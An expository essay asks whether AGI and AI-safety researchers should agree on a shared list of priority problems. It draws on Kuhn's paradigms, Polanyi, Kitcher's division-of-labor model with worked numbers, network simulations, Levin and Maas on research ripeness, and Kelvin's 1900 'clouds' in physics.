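# Should artificial general intelligence research agree on its priority problems?

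## What it would mean for AGI research to agree on priority problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the range of cognitive abilities that human beings have, unlike a program that can only play chess or sort photographs. In some sciences, researchers largely agree on their priority problems, the unsolved problems they think deserve attention and money before others. Researchers who want to build AGI or make it safe disagree about theirs, and it is unclear whether they would make more progress if they agreed.

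Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice affects which problems look pressing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) compares with the company's latest results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests for this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Hendrycks and colleagues count mental speed as an ability in its own right, whereas under OpenAI's definition slow reactions matter only where they impair paid work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based on cognitive tasks leaves out physical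 ones such as walking. Anyone who accepts such a definition can exclude much of robotics from the list of problems.

### Who works on AGI

The name "AGI" at first belonged to a small group outside mainstream AI. Pei Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts that the founders of AI wanted thinking machines, but most of their successors in the 1970s and 1980s turned to special-purpose programs. About 40 researchers who wanted to return to the original aim met at a workshop in 2006. They have held AGI conferences since 2008, launched a journal in 2009, and set up a society. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book that launched the field, recalls in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that if you talked about building real thinking machines in the lean years of the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". Musser then describes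 how business leaders took over the term.

Those businesses, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now build the systems most people think of when they hear "AGI". Their main products are large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Wang complains that many people treat "AGI" and "LLM" as the same thing and have never heard of the alternatives.

Safety researchers are the other large group. Many of them work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some work at the companies and others at outside organizations such as Redwood Research, so they aren't clearly separate from the builders. They don't form a single school either. In the comments on *Open problems create paradigms* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant complained that the competing schools of AI safety could not even agree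 on a name for the field.

### Central problems and serious problems

A problem can be a priority because it is central, serious, or both. It is central if many other problems in the field depend on its solution. It is serious if leaving it unsolved would block or undermine the field's goal.

Yarrow Bouchard's essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists six candidates: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested sub-tasks), continual learning (learning after release), learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Generalization, the ability to cope with things unlike the training data, is a good candidate for a central problem. Bouchard illustrates it with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th. A system that generalized well would be more data-efficient, because it would need fewer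 examples of each new thing, and more reliable, because it would fail in fewer unfamiliar situations.

Reliability is a serious problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if LLMs proved an economic disappointment, unreliability would be the most likely reason, since people would still "have to look over the answers and double-check everything". Even rare errors add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. Yet reliability may not be central, because engineers might fix it with better checking and find that the fix didn't help with any other problem on the list.

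Lists like this one go out of date fast. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that LLMs had made no progress on any of the six problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard reports that the score fell to 62.7% in the standard set-up, which removes the model's record of its own reasoning after every move. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim of no progress on generalization.

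### Goal, problems, measure, approach

"Agreement" can also mean several things. Researchers in a field can agree on:

- a goal, which is what they are trying to build or explain;
- a list of problems, which says what stands in the way and perhaps in what order to tackle it;
- a measure of progress, such as a benchmark, a fixed task with data and a score on which people compare systems;
- an approach, meaning the theories and techniques they use.

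Researchers can share a goal without sharing a way of measuring intelligence or a technique. The community around the AGI conferences loosely shares a goal, which Wang calls a vague consensus on reproducing intelligence as a whole in computers. Beyond that, some members want to copy the structure of the brain and others human behavior, while still others start from problem-solving capability, a set of cognitive functions or general principles of rationality. According to Wang, the best route to one of these is usually a poor route to the rest. The members also have no common way of measuring intelligence and no common technique.

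ARC-AGI-3 is the opposite case, a shared measure without an agreed goal. Companies compete on the test and publish their scores. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that when Astra neared the maximum score, the nonprofit that runs the test said a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle environments lack the open-endedness of the real world.

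### Kuhn's vocabulary

People who argue about whether AGI research should agree on its priority problems often borrow terms from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn defined normal science as research that builds on past achievements which a scientific community accepts, for a time, as its foundation. He called such an achievement a paradigm if it was impressive enough to draw people away from rival schools and unfinished enough to leave them plenty to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives scientists new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for judging the answers. Scientists who share a paradigm therefore agree on which problems to work on, how to approach them, and how to measure success.

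In *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, Daniel Burfoot (2011) recalls hearing a visiting researcher describe a measurement of the Casimir effect in 2003, when Burfoot was a physics student. The effect is a minute force that pushes two mirrors together when they are about a micron apart. The experiment was very difficult, others had already measured the effect, and the result matched the theory to within 1%. Everyone considered it a success. Burfoot thinks that if the result had not matched, physicists would have blamed the experiment and kept the theory. Kuhn thought that such work, which an outsider might well call a waste of money, gave a mature science its detail and depth, and he accepted the "drastically restricted vision" that came with it.

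A pre-paradigm field has no such achievement to build on. Kuhn's best-known case is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction to be the basic phenomenon and treated repulsion as a side effect. Another thought electricity was a fluid and concentrated on conduction. Some of its members tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar persuaded most electricians, who then knew which experiments were worth doing.

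The electricians agreed on their central problem only after somebody had produced a striking result. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) quotes a passage in which Kuhn says that debates about methods and problems in a pre-paradigm field mostly harden the existing schools. One commenter on the post *Open problems create paradigms* makes a similar objection to its title, arguing that creating a paradigm takes a solution and not just a statement of the problem. If that is right, Kuhn's history offers little precedent for AGI researchers trying to agree on priorities before they have such a result. They have already departed from his pattern once, by founding specialist journals and societies without a paradigm. Kuhn observed that these usually arrive with a field's first paradigm, though he made an exception for fields such as medicine and technology that serve an outside need.

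An anomaly is an observation that does not fit the accepted theory. Scientists ignore most anomalies or explain them away, and only an accumulation of troublesome ones produces a crisis and, sometimes, a new paradigm. Anomalies can also be hard to see. Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* describes how the standard test for the "goodness" of air, which had served chemists well, concealed the discovery of oxygen from Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier in the 1770s. Both men mixed two volumes of oxygen with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and chemists expected any other gas to leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so they took it for a kind of air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained.

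### Burfoot's claim that AI had no paradigm

In 2011 Burfoot used Kuhn's terms to call AI "a field without a paradigm". He argued that a paradigm must define which topics are legitimate, which open problems are important and how to judge a new result. AI researchers had proposed many definitions of intelligence, but none was widely accepted. His evidence included the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose later chapters did not depend on the earlier ones. A robotics specialist did not need to know the search methods at the start of the book. Researchers were left to define their own questions, and they picked ones that their favorite methods could handle.

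Burfoot did not think a common benchmark would fix this. Researchers in automated planning had shared one formal language, STRIPS, for decades. It describes a situation as a set of statements (this truck is in Miami) and an action as a change to that set (move the truck to Houston). They also shared test problems about delivering packages and managing airport traffic. Progress was still slow, partly because the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Burfoot suspected that newer planners scored better because their designers had exploited peculiarities of the test problems.

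A year after Burfoot's book appeared, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began a long run of successes. Researchers have described its adoption in computer vision, one of Burfoot's main targets, in Kuhn's terms, according to *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025). The large companies have since converged on scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). So Burfoot was wrong to think that AI could make systematic progress only in narrow domains until it had the kind of paradigm he wanted. But he still has a point about definitions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

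### How priorities reach research

Priorities shape research mainly through money and careers. Kuhn wrote that scientists will even build synchrotrons and radio telescopes if a paradigm assures them that the facts they seek are important. The same assurance helps persuade funders to pay for these machines.

The most direct route is the grant call, in which a funder names problems and applicants shape their proposals to fit. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), a French-language call for alignment research, has headings ranging from information theory and cryptography to red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for more ideas. A list written by a company's staff can therefore influence how another organization spends its money.

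Prizes work through publicity as well as cash. *Open problems create paradigms* explains that whoever solves a problem gains status once it is common knowledge that the problem is hard and important, and people can recognize a solution. It also warns that problems that are easy to explain will attract more status than valuable ones that are hard to explain. In September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), warned of another drawback of publicity: even a rumor about a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions to themselves.

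Peer review and hiring act more slowly. Reviewers who share a view of what matters can reject a competent paper because it is about something else. Burfoot compares a paradigm to the rules of a game whose prizes are grants, tenure and fame, and finds it fitting that journals call reviewers referees. New graduate students seldom know enough to tell which questions are important, so their supervisors often choose their thesis topics. Students thus become experts in the problems their supervisors considered important, and departments hire from among those experts.

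In AGI research, company budgets are now far larger than these academic sources of funding. Musser writes that the term "AGI" has steered trillions of dollars in investment. For some years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, so money depended on how the term was defined. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) reports Brockman's statement that the term no longer has that function and is now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

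### The case for a shared standard and the case against

The case for a shared standard is that researchers who agree on which problems are central and serious can build on one another's results, whereas now they keep returning to debates about the field's foundations. Newcomers and funders would also see where help is needed, including on serious problems that nobody expects to profit from solving.

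The argument against agreement is that nobody yet knows which problems are central. If researchers agree before there is enough evidence to choose between rival problems or approaches, nearly all the effort in AGI research could go into one approach. If that approach is wrong, the people who might have found the mistake would have neither grants nor jobs.

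## Why a field might gain or lose by concentrating its effort

### What researchers gain from a shared problem

Researchers can divide up a problem only if they roughly agree on what it is. In what Kuhn called normal science, they do agree, so one physicist can spend years on a measurement and another can start from the result.

Shared tools have a similar effect in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) examined the spread of the transformer, a neural-network design that engineers created for translation and then used for images, speech and protein folding. They doubted several of the usual arguments for a single design. But they accepted that researchers could now read papers from neighboring specialties and borrow their techniques, whereas reading papers on language used to require training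 in computational linguistics. This benefit came from a common approach, and researchers working on speech and on proteins didn't have to agree about which problem mattered more.

Agreement also helps funders, who have to compare projects they can't judge themselves. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge neighboring specialties, and these overlapping judgments form a chain from astronomy to medicine. He thought the resulting standards let funders move money from subjects that yield little to those that are growing. He admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and can suppress original work for a time. But he thought science had to accept this risk, because without an authoritative opinion cranks would fill the journals and politics would decide appointments.

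Agreeing on priority problems may also make it harder for researchers to avoid difficult questions. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask colleagues what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were doing their work at Bell Labs if it was not important and would not lead to anything important. The forum post *Research Hamming Questions* turns this into a written exercise. One prompt is about work that only appears to address the main problem. The post compares this to pica, a condition in which people who lack iron crave ice.

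Hamming counted a problem as important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it. In the comments on the post, one reader worries that alignment might fail this test, and another replies that Hamming's scheme doesn't quite fit pre-paradigm fields. A third tries the exercise on alignment and lists barriers that include "We don't know what agents are" and "We don't know what alignment means". So Hamming's question can embarrass people who know the hard problems and avoid them, but it is less useful to people who can't yet state the problem. Nor does the question require a field to agree on a list, since two people could give different answers and both work on something important.

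### Why a committee may choose badly

Polanyi wanted shared standards of merit but opposed central plans. He imagined a team assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers divide the pieces and work separately, few of each helper's pieces will fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can see what the latest piece has made possible and look for the next one. If a director gave all the orders, the team could act only on what that one person noticed. Scientists watch one another through publications, and Polanyi concluded that they already coordinate their work without anyone in charge.

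Polanyi's main evidence was an episode he took part in. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on state money for British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that deserved preference because universities were neglecting them. Polanyi helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. Sir Charles Darwin, who had signed the request, called the reports "rather disappointing". A year later the Society sent the universities a letter that singled out seven proposals for new schools of research. The letter seems to have had almost no effect. The chemists had recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry there.

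One failed exercise by the Royal Society is far too little evidence for Polanyi's conclusion that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do spontaneously. The account also comes from Polanyi himself, who had opposed the exercise from the start. The universities were free to ignore the letter, and a list with grants attached might have had a large effect, good or bad.

The jigsaw analogy is also a poor fit for AGI research. Anyone can see whether a jigsaw piece fits, but AGI researchers often disagree about whether a result is a step toward AGI. Companies also keep some results secret. Polanyi set aside industrial and government laboratories, but companies now spend far more on AGI than universities do.

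Michael Polanyi is more convincing on the danger that a list of priority problems will be wrong. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio program about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. Within months the atomic bomb had provided one. Einstein could not have foreseen it forty years earlier, because it depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that had not yet been made. A committee looking for new sources of energy in 1900 would have had no reason to fund work on relativity.

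A committee would also have to make some non-technical judgments. Polanyi divided the scientific value of a result into its accuracy, its importance for the rest of science and the interest of its subject. He thought physics did better on the first two and biology on the third, but he gave no rule for weighing them against each other. In AGI research the unstated judgment is usually about the goal, because a problem is serious only in relation to a goal. A company that wants to automate office work will put reliability near the top. Someone who mainly fears that people will lose control of AI will put alignment first, even if it delays the product. If a committee publishes one of these rankings as "the central problems of AGI", readers may mistake a choice of goal for a finding. The committee can at least state its goal first, so that people who reject the goal know why they disagree with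 the list.

### Kitcher's model of divided labor

A field loses more from a bad choice when more of its researchers make it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrates this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), where he imagines many chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the group would have done better if a few had chosen the less promising method.

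Kitcher gives each approach a "return function", the chance that the approach will produce the answer if *n* people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody works on it and rises toward a ceiling, *p*, as more people join. One of his versions is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* determines how quickly the chance rises as people join. For simplicity, he assumes that the two approaches can't both succeed.

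Suppose a field has twenty researchers, one problem and two approaches. Approach A is sound with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3, and they are never both sound. If *n* people work on a sound approach, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/10). If all twenty choose A, the field's chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−2)), or 0.52. An even split raises it to 0.57, and the best split, thirteen on A and seven on B, raises it to 0.59.

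Splitting a field's effort helps because each additional person on an approach adds less than the one before. When nineteen people are working on A, the twentieth raises the chance of success by less than 0.01. The first person on B raises it by almost 0.03, even though B is only half as likely to be sound. People should move from A to B until one more person would add the same to either. For *N* researchers, Kitcher's formula gives this point as *n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k* people on A, which is about 13.5 here. With the same odds, a field of seven or fewer should all work on A.

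The split also protects the field if it misjudges the odds. Suppose everyone has them backwards, and B is the approach with the 0.6 chance. With all twenty people on A, the chance of success is 0.26, but with the 13/7 split it is 0.52.

Now suppose that an approach needs at least fifteen people to work, and that a sound approach with that many people is certain to succeed. Putting all twenty people on A gives a 0.6 chance of success, while the 13/7 split gives zero because neither team is large enough.

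Kitcher also considers a more gradual kind of critical mass, in which progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and levels off when the approach has as many people as it can use. The last column of the table uses his formula, assuming that progress levels off at fifteen people.

| People on A / B | Diminishing returns | Nothing below 15 people | Slow start, full effect at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
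| 20 / 0 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 18 / 2 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 13 / 7 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.67 |

Whether a field should concentrate its effort depends on the shape of the returns, and the claim that "some problems need a critical mass" is too vague to settle the matter. The 13/7 split is the best option if returns start gradually but useless if there is a hard threshold. If returns leveled off only at twenty people or more, everyone should work on A even with the gradual start.

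The table also separates agreement on a problem from agreement on how to approach it, which people often confuse. In every row, all twenty researchers are working on the same problem, but they can still spread themselves over different approaches.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this, whether or not du Toit was being reasonable. He takes the same view of Joseph Priestley, who, unlike du Toit, turned out to be wrong. Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly release, long after most chemists had given it up.

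### Will researchers spread out by themselves?

A field might not need a planner to divide its effort well. Kitcher imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize, which goes to a random member of the successful team. Because a crowded team has more rivals for the prize, a scientist can have a better chance of winning it by joining a less promising approach with fewer people. In the example with diminishing returns, two of the twenty would move to B, and a third would then do better to stay on A. Their ambition would raise the field's chance of success to 0.56, a little over half of the way from 0.52 to the best possible 0.59.

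Ambition won't draw researchers to an approach that needs fifteen people, because anyone who switches alone gets nothing. Forty people competing for a prize could all stay on approach A, with a 0.6 chance of success, even though moving fifteen of them to approach B would raise the chance to 0.9. Kitcher's remedy is to have laboratory directors who can take their whole group with them, since fifteen people who moved together would each have a better chance of the prize than before. Funders could presumably have the same effect by paying for a whole team at once. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) likewise argues that institutions inside and outside science can bring about a division of labor, although moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice.

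These results depend on the prize-seekers knowing how many people are working on each approach and how likely it is to succeed. Kitcher defends this as an idealization of scientists' rough sense that a method is overcrowded or hopeless. But Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different behavior. They concluded that the model can't show that competition for credit produces the best division. Their criticism concerns whether researchers will reach the best split, so it doesn't affect the arithmetic in the worked example, which only identifies that split.

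Kitcher also treats the prospects of each approach as fixed, whereas in machine learning they depend partly on earlier work. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe how researchers have spent years building software, skills and intuitions around neural networks. Anyone who tries a rival method lacks these and will probably get worse results at first, even if the method is better in principle. In one case, researchers added some of the engineering improvements that came with transformers to an older kind of image network, and it became competitive with transformers on large image datasets. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that finding out whether an alternative is better requires putting comparable time and energy into it. If so, B's poor record is weak evidence against B in a field that has concentrated on A for a decade.

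An agreed problem can attract too many people or too few. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model scientists who can either join the race for a famous problem or continue their ordinary research. The winner takes the whole reward. Everyone who joins has to commit resources to enter and give up other work, and the strongest researchers are the most likely to join. They find no general reason why these private decisions should produce the best result for society. If a problem brings more prestige than its solution is worth to others, the race uses up effort that would have done more good elsewhere. A useful problem with little prestige can attract too few people.

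Bergstrom and colleagues also find that rewarding partial solutions can be a mistake. In their example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. They first have to find the mutations responsible and then work out the biochemistry. The first stage brings twice the reward of the second. Both scientists compete in the first stage, but if the second is a little expensive to enter, Elton drops out and Daniela takes 60% longer on average than the two of them would have taken. Some people in Elton's position, they point out, would have stayed to the end if credit had gone only to the complete solution. A priority list that breaks a problem into steps and rewards each one could therefore draw many researchers to the early steps but leave few working on the later ones.

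### How much should researchers listen to one another?

Researchers who constantly share results may converge on one approach even if nobody tells them to. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better and shares the results with certain colleagues, and everyone then revises their opinion. If everyone hears from everyone else, an unlucky run of early results can make the whole community abandon the better method at the same time. After that, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, misleading results spread more slowly and some scientists keep testing the better method. In the simulations, these less connected communities took longer to agree but settled on the better method more often.

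Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied that the effect appears only in a narrow range of cases, where the question is hard to settle because the community is small, each round produces little data, and the two methods are nearly equally good. In other cases, a well-connected community agreed faster than a less connected one and was about as reliable. AGI research has far more people than Zollman's simulated communities, but it has few experiments that could decide between whole approaches, so it is hard to say whether the effect would appear there. Either way, Zollman's result is a weak basis for telling AGI researchers to talk to one another less.

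A more recent simulation, in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), examines advice from AI systems. It gave 100 simulated researchers the same problem, made up of twenty yes-or-no decisions. In drug research, for example, one decision might be which animal to use for a test. In the main set-up, the value of each decision depended on nine others, so a change that helped one researcher could hurt another. In each round, a researcher could copy a more successful neighbor, try changing one decision in their own area of expertise, or ask an AI system about ten of the twenty decisions. The system gave everyone the same answer, which was what the best performer in the community was currently doing. Researchers adopted a change only if it improved their results.

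Across 1,000 runs of each setting, this uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. Its effect on the final results depended on how closely the ten decisions that the system covered were linked to the other ten. When the two sets were nearly independent, light or moderate use improved the results. When they were more closely linked, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use made the community worse off. Researchers with broad expertise often gained at first but lost in the end, because they had stopped exploring too early.

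Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the system picked at random from the top tenth of performers, which helped only when the two halves of the problem were nearly independent. In the other, it fitted its advice to what each researcher was already doing, which helped much more widely. But the second system, unlike any real adviser, had perfect information about every researcher's methods and what each change would achieve.

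The simulated researchers could see immediately how good any strategy was. Real researchers may not discover for years that a recommendation was bad, and Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad recommendations to do more harm in practice. All the simulated researchers had the same problem and the same measure of success from the beginning, and the harm came from their copying one another's approach. The simulation is therefore evidence about monocultures, in which almost everyone takes the same approach, and gives no reason to avoid a common list of problems.

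### When a problem is ripe

Governments have sometimes solved a problem faster by concentrating people and money on it, most famously in the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how to tell whether AGI is ready for such a project. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each cost about 0.4% of US economic output, equivalent to about $80 billion a year for the 2020 economy.

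Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its output on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem down into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and engineers could work on many of these at once. Levin and Maas describe this as an increase in the problem's "surface area". When the surface area is small, progress depends on a sequence of ideas from a few people, and hiring thousands more will not speed it up much.

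A problem's surface area helps to show which return function it has, a question Kitcher's model leaves open. If the surface area is small, an approach soon has all the people it can use, and any others would do more good on a rival approach. If it is large, a big team can keep making progress, while a small team may never finish. The idea of surface area also answers part of Polanyi's objection. He was right that nobody in 1900 could have planned the route to the bomb, but by 1942 people could plan the remaining steps.

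Levin and Maas propose six signs that a problem is ripe:

- researchers can name sub-problems which would together add up to a solution;
- they can estimate how much progress a given amount of money, data or computing power will buy;
- progress depends more on equipment than on unpredictable ideas;
- there are several ways around each likely obstacle, so that one failure does not stop the project;
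- tests give quick results;
- well-informed companies and governments behave as if the goal were near.

The first sign is essentially a list of problems, and solving all of them must be enough to produce AGI. A list of things current systems do badly does not meet this standard. The fourth sign is a reason to keep several approaches going even in a concentrated project.

Misjudging whether a problem is ripe can be expensive. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency understood the problem too poorly and started too soon.

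In 2020 they thought that AGI was probably not ripe yet either. One reason was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although technology companies could have paid that much if anyone had made a convincing case. That reason no longer applies, because investment in AGI is now far larger. By their sixth sign, this increase is evidence that the laboratories have found ways to use the money. It is weaker evidence that AGI is near, because investors can be wrong about ripeness, as DARPA was.

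## Physics around 1900: what the lists of problems caught and missed

Two scientists gave famous lectures on open problems in 1900. On April 27 the British physicist Lord Kelvin told the Royal Institution in London that two "clouds" obscured the theory of heat and light. On August 8 the German mathematician David Hilbert presented ten unsolved problems to a congress in Paris, and later published a list of 23. Enough time has passed to compare both lists with what happened next.

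### The first cloud: the Earth and the ether

Most physicists in 1900 assumed that light waves needed a medium to travel through, as sound needs air, and they called it the ether. In *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light*, the expanded text of his lecture, Kelvin (1901) described the ether as an elastic solid, since it had to resist changes of shape to carry light's sideways vibrations. His first cloud was how the Earth could move through such a solid.

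Kelvin suggested that ether and matter might occupy the same space, so that the ether streamed through the Earth undisturbed at about 30 kilometers per second. This agreed with the way the Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of the stars, but not with an experiment that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had reported in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves out and back along paths at right angles, and compared them on their return. If *v* is the Earth's speed through the ether and *c* is the speed of light, a round trip of length 2*L* should take (2*L*/*c*)/(1 − *v*²/*c*²) along the direction of motion and (2*L*/*c*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) across it. These times differ by only about one part in 200 million. Their apparatus could detect this difference, but they found nothing of the expected size.

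Kelvin could see no flaw in the experiment. He mentioned a "brilliant suggestion" by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that motion through the ether might shorten the apparatus by just enough to hide the effect, but he still called the cloud "very dense". Einstein resolved the problem in 1905 with his special theory of relativity, which has no ether and assumes that the speed of light is the same for every observer in uniform motion. The shortening remains in his theory, but as a consequence of how moving observers measure space and time.

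### The second cloud: the heat capacity of gases

Kelvin devoted 45 of his 56 numbered paragraphs to the second cloud, which concerned the equipartition theorem of James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann. Under this theorem, energy is divided equally, on average, among the independent ways a molecule can hold it. For one mole of gas at temperature *T*, each share is *RT*/2, where *R* is a constant. Each share therefore adds *R*/2 to the gas's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the gas by one degree.

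A helium atom can move in three directions, each of which should contribute *R*/2 to the heat capacity, so helium should have a heat capacity of 3*R*/2, and it does. A molecule of two atoms, such as oxygen, can also rotate about two axes and vibrate along the bond between the atoms. The vibration counts twice, because it involves both motion and the stretching of the bond. That makes seven contributions, or 7*R*/2. But experimenters measured about 5*R*/2, as if the bond were perfectly rigid (Montambaux, 2026, *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*). Larger molecules have more ways to vibrate, so their heat capacities should have been higher, but they stayed roughly the same.

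Kelvin made the comparison using the speed of sound, which depends on the ratio of a gas's heat capacities at constant pressure and at constant volume. Under the theorem, this ratio minus one equals 2 divided by the number of shares, so for a gas of two-atom molecules the result could be at most 2/7, or 0.286. The measured value for air was 0.406, close to 2/5. Kelvin thought this disproved the theorem. Even helium troubled him, because its light contains many spectral lines, which he took as evidence of internal vibrations that should have had their own shares of energy.

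He also tried to show that the theorem was bad mathematics. His assistant, William Anderson, worked out more than 5,000 impacts by hand, sometimes shuffling numbered cards to choose the speeds at random. In one test, an atom in a small cage collided 300 times with atoms from outside. Under the theorem, the caged atom and the outside atoms should have had the same average energy, but the outside atoms had 2.41 times as much. Kelvin ended by proposing that physicists deny the theorem's conclusion.

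Lord Rayleigh accepted the same measurements but disagreed with Kelvin about what was wrong. In a paper from January 1900, which Kelvin quoted at length, he defended the theorem and placed the difficulty in "general dynamics". Engineers can treat a very stiff rod as rigid, but under the theorem, a bond's vibration gets its full share of energy no matter how stiff the bond is. Rayleigh was closer to the truth. The theorem does follow from classical mechanics under standard assumptions, but classical mechanics fails for molecules. In quantum theory, a vibration can take up energy only in steps. For a stiff bond, the step is larger than most collisions at room temperature can supply, so the vibration adds almost nothing and five shares remain. Einstein applied this idea to vibrating atoms in 1907.

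Kelvin and Rayleigh therefore agreed on the problem and how to measure it, but not on the approach. Rayleigh had described the problem well, but this did not help him recognize the solution. In a letter to the Solvay congress of 1911, where leading physicists met to discuss quanta, he returned to the two-atom molecule and called the quantum explanation "truly paradoxical".

### The version in the textbooks

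Kelvin did not mention black-body radiation in his lecture, although many textbooks say it was his second cloud. A black body absorbs all the light that falls on it, and the problem was to explain how much light it gives off at each frequency when it is hot. In *Kelvin's clouds*, Passon (2021) found thirteen accounts of the lecture in textbooks and popular science books. All thirteen were wrong in some way, and twelve made this mistake about the second cloud.

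When Kelvin lectured in April 1900, physicists had little reason to list black-body radiation, the problem that led to quantum theory, as a crisis. Wilhelm Wien had proposed a formula in 1896 that fitted the measurements very well. Montambaux dates the trouble to around that summer, when experimenters in Berlin confirmed that the formula failed at low frequencies. Max Planck heard about their results on October 7. He presented a better formula on October 19, and on December 14 he derived it by dividing energy into units proportional to frequency. Historians still debate whether he meant this as a claim about nature or as a device for the calculation.

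Kelvin's omission mattered little, because a problem he did list, the heat capacities of gases, had the same underlying cause. Passon cites the historian Helge Kragh's view that Einstein's work on heat capacity did much to interest physicists in Planck's quanta, since heat capacity was a more traditional subject than radiation. A list of problems can omit one symptom of a fault and still lead researchers to the fault through another symptom.

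Kelvin never called the clouds small or said they would soon disappear, though the textbooks also tend to present him as a complacent man who thought physics was almost finished. Passon reports that none of Kelvin's writings contain the line often attributed to him, that there is "nothing new to be discovered in physics". It may be a distortion of a remark by Michelson, who did say that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered. Other physicists were arguing about foundations, and some wanted to rebuild all of physics on electromagnetism. Kelvin still insisted on mechanical models, and by 1900 many of his colleagues thought he was out of date.

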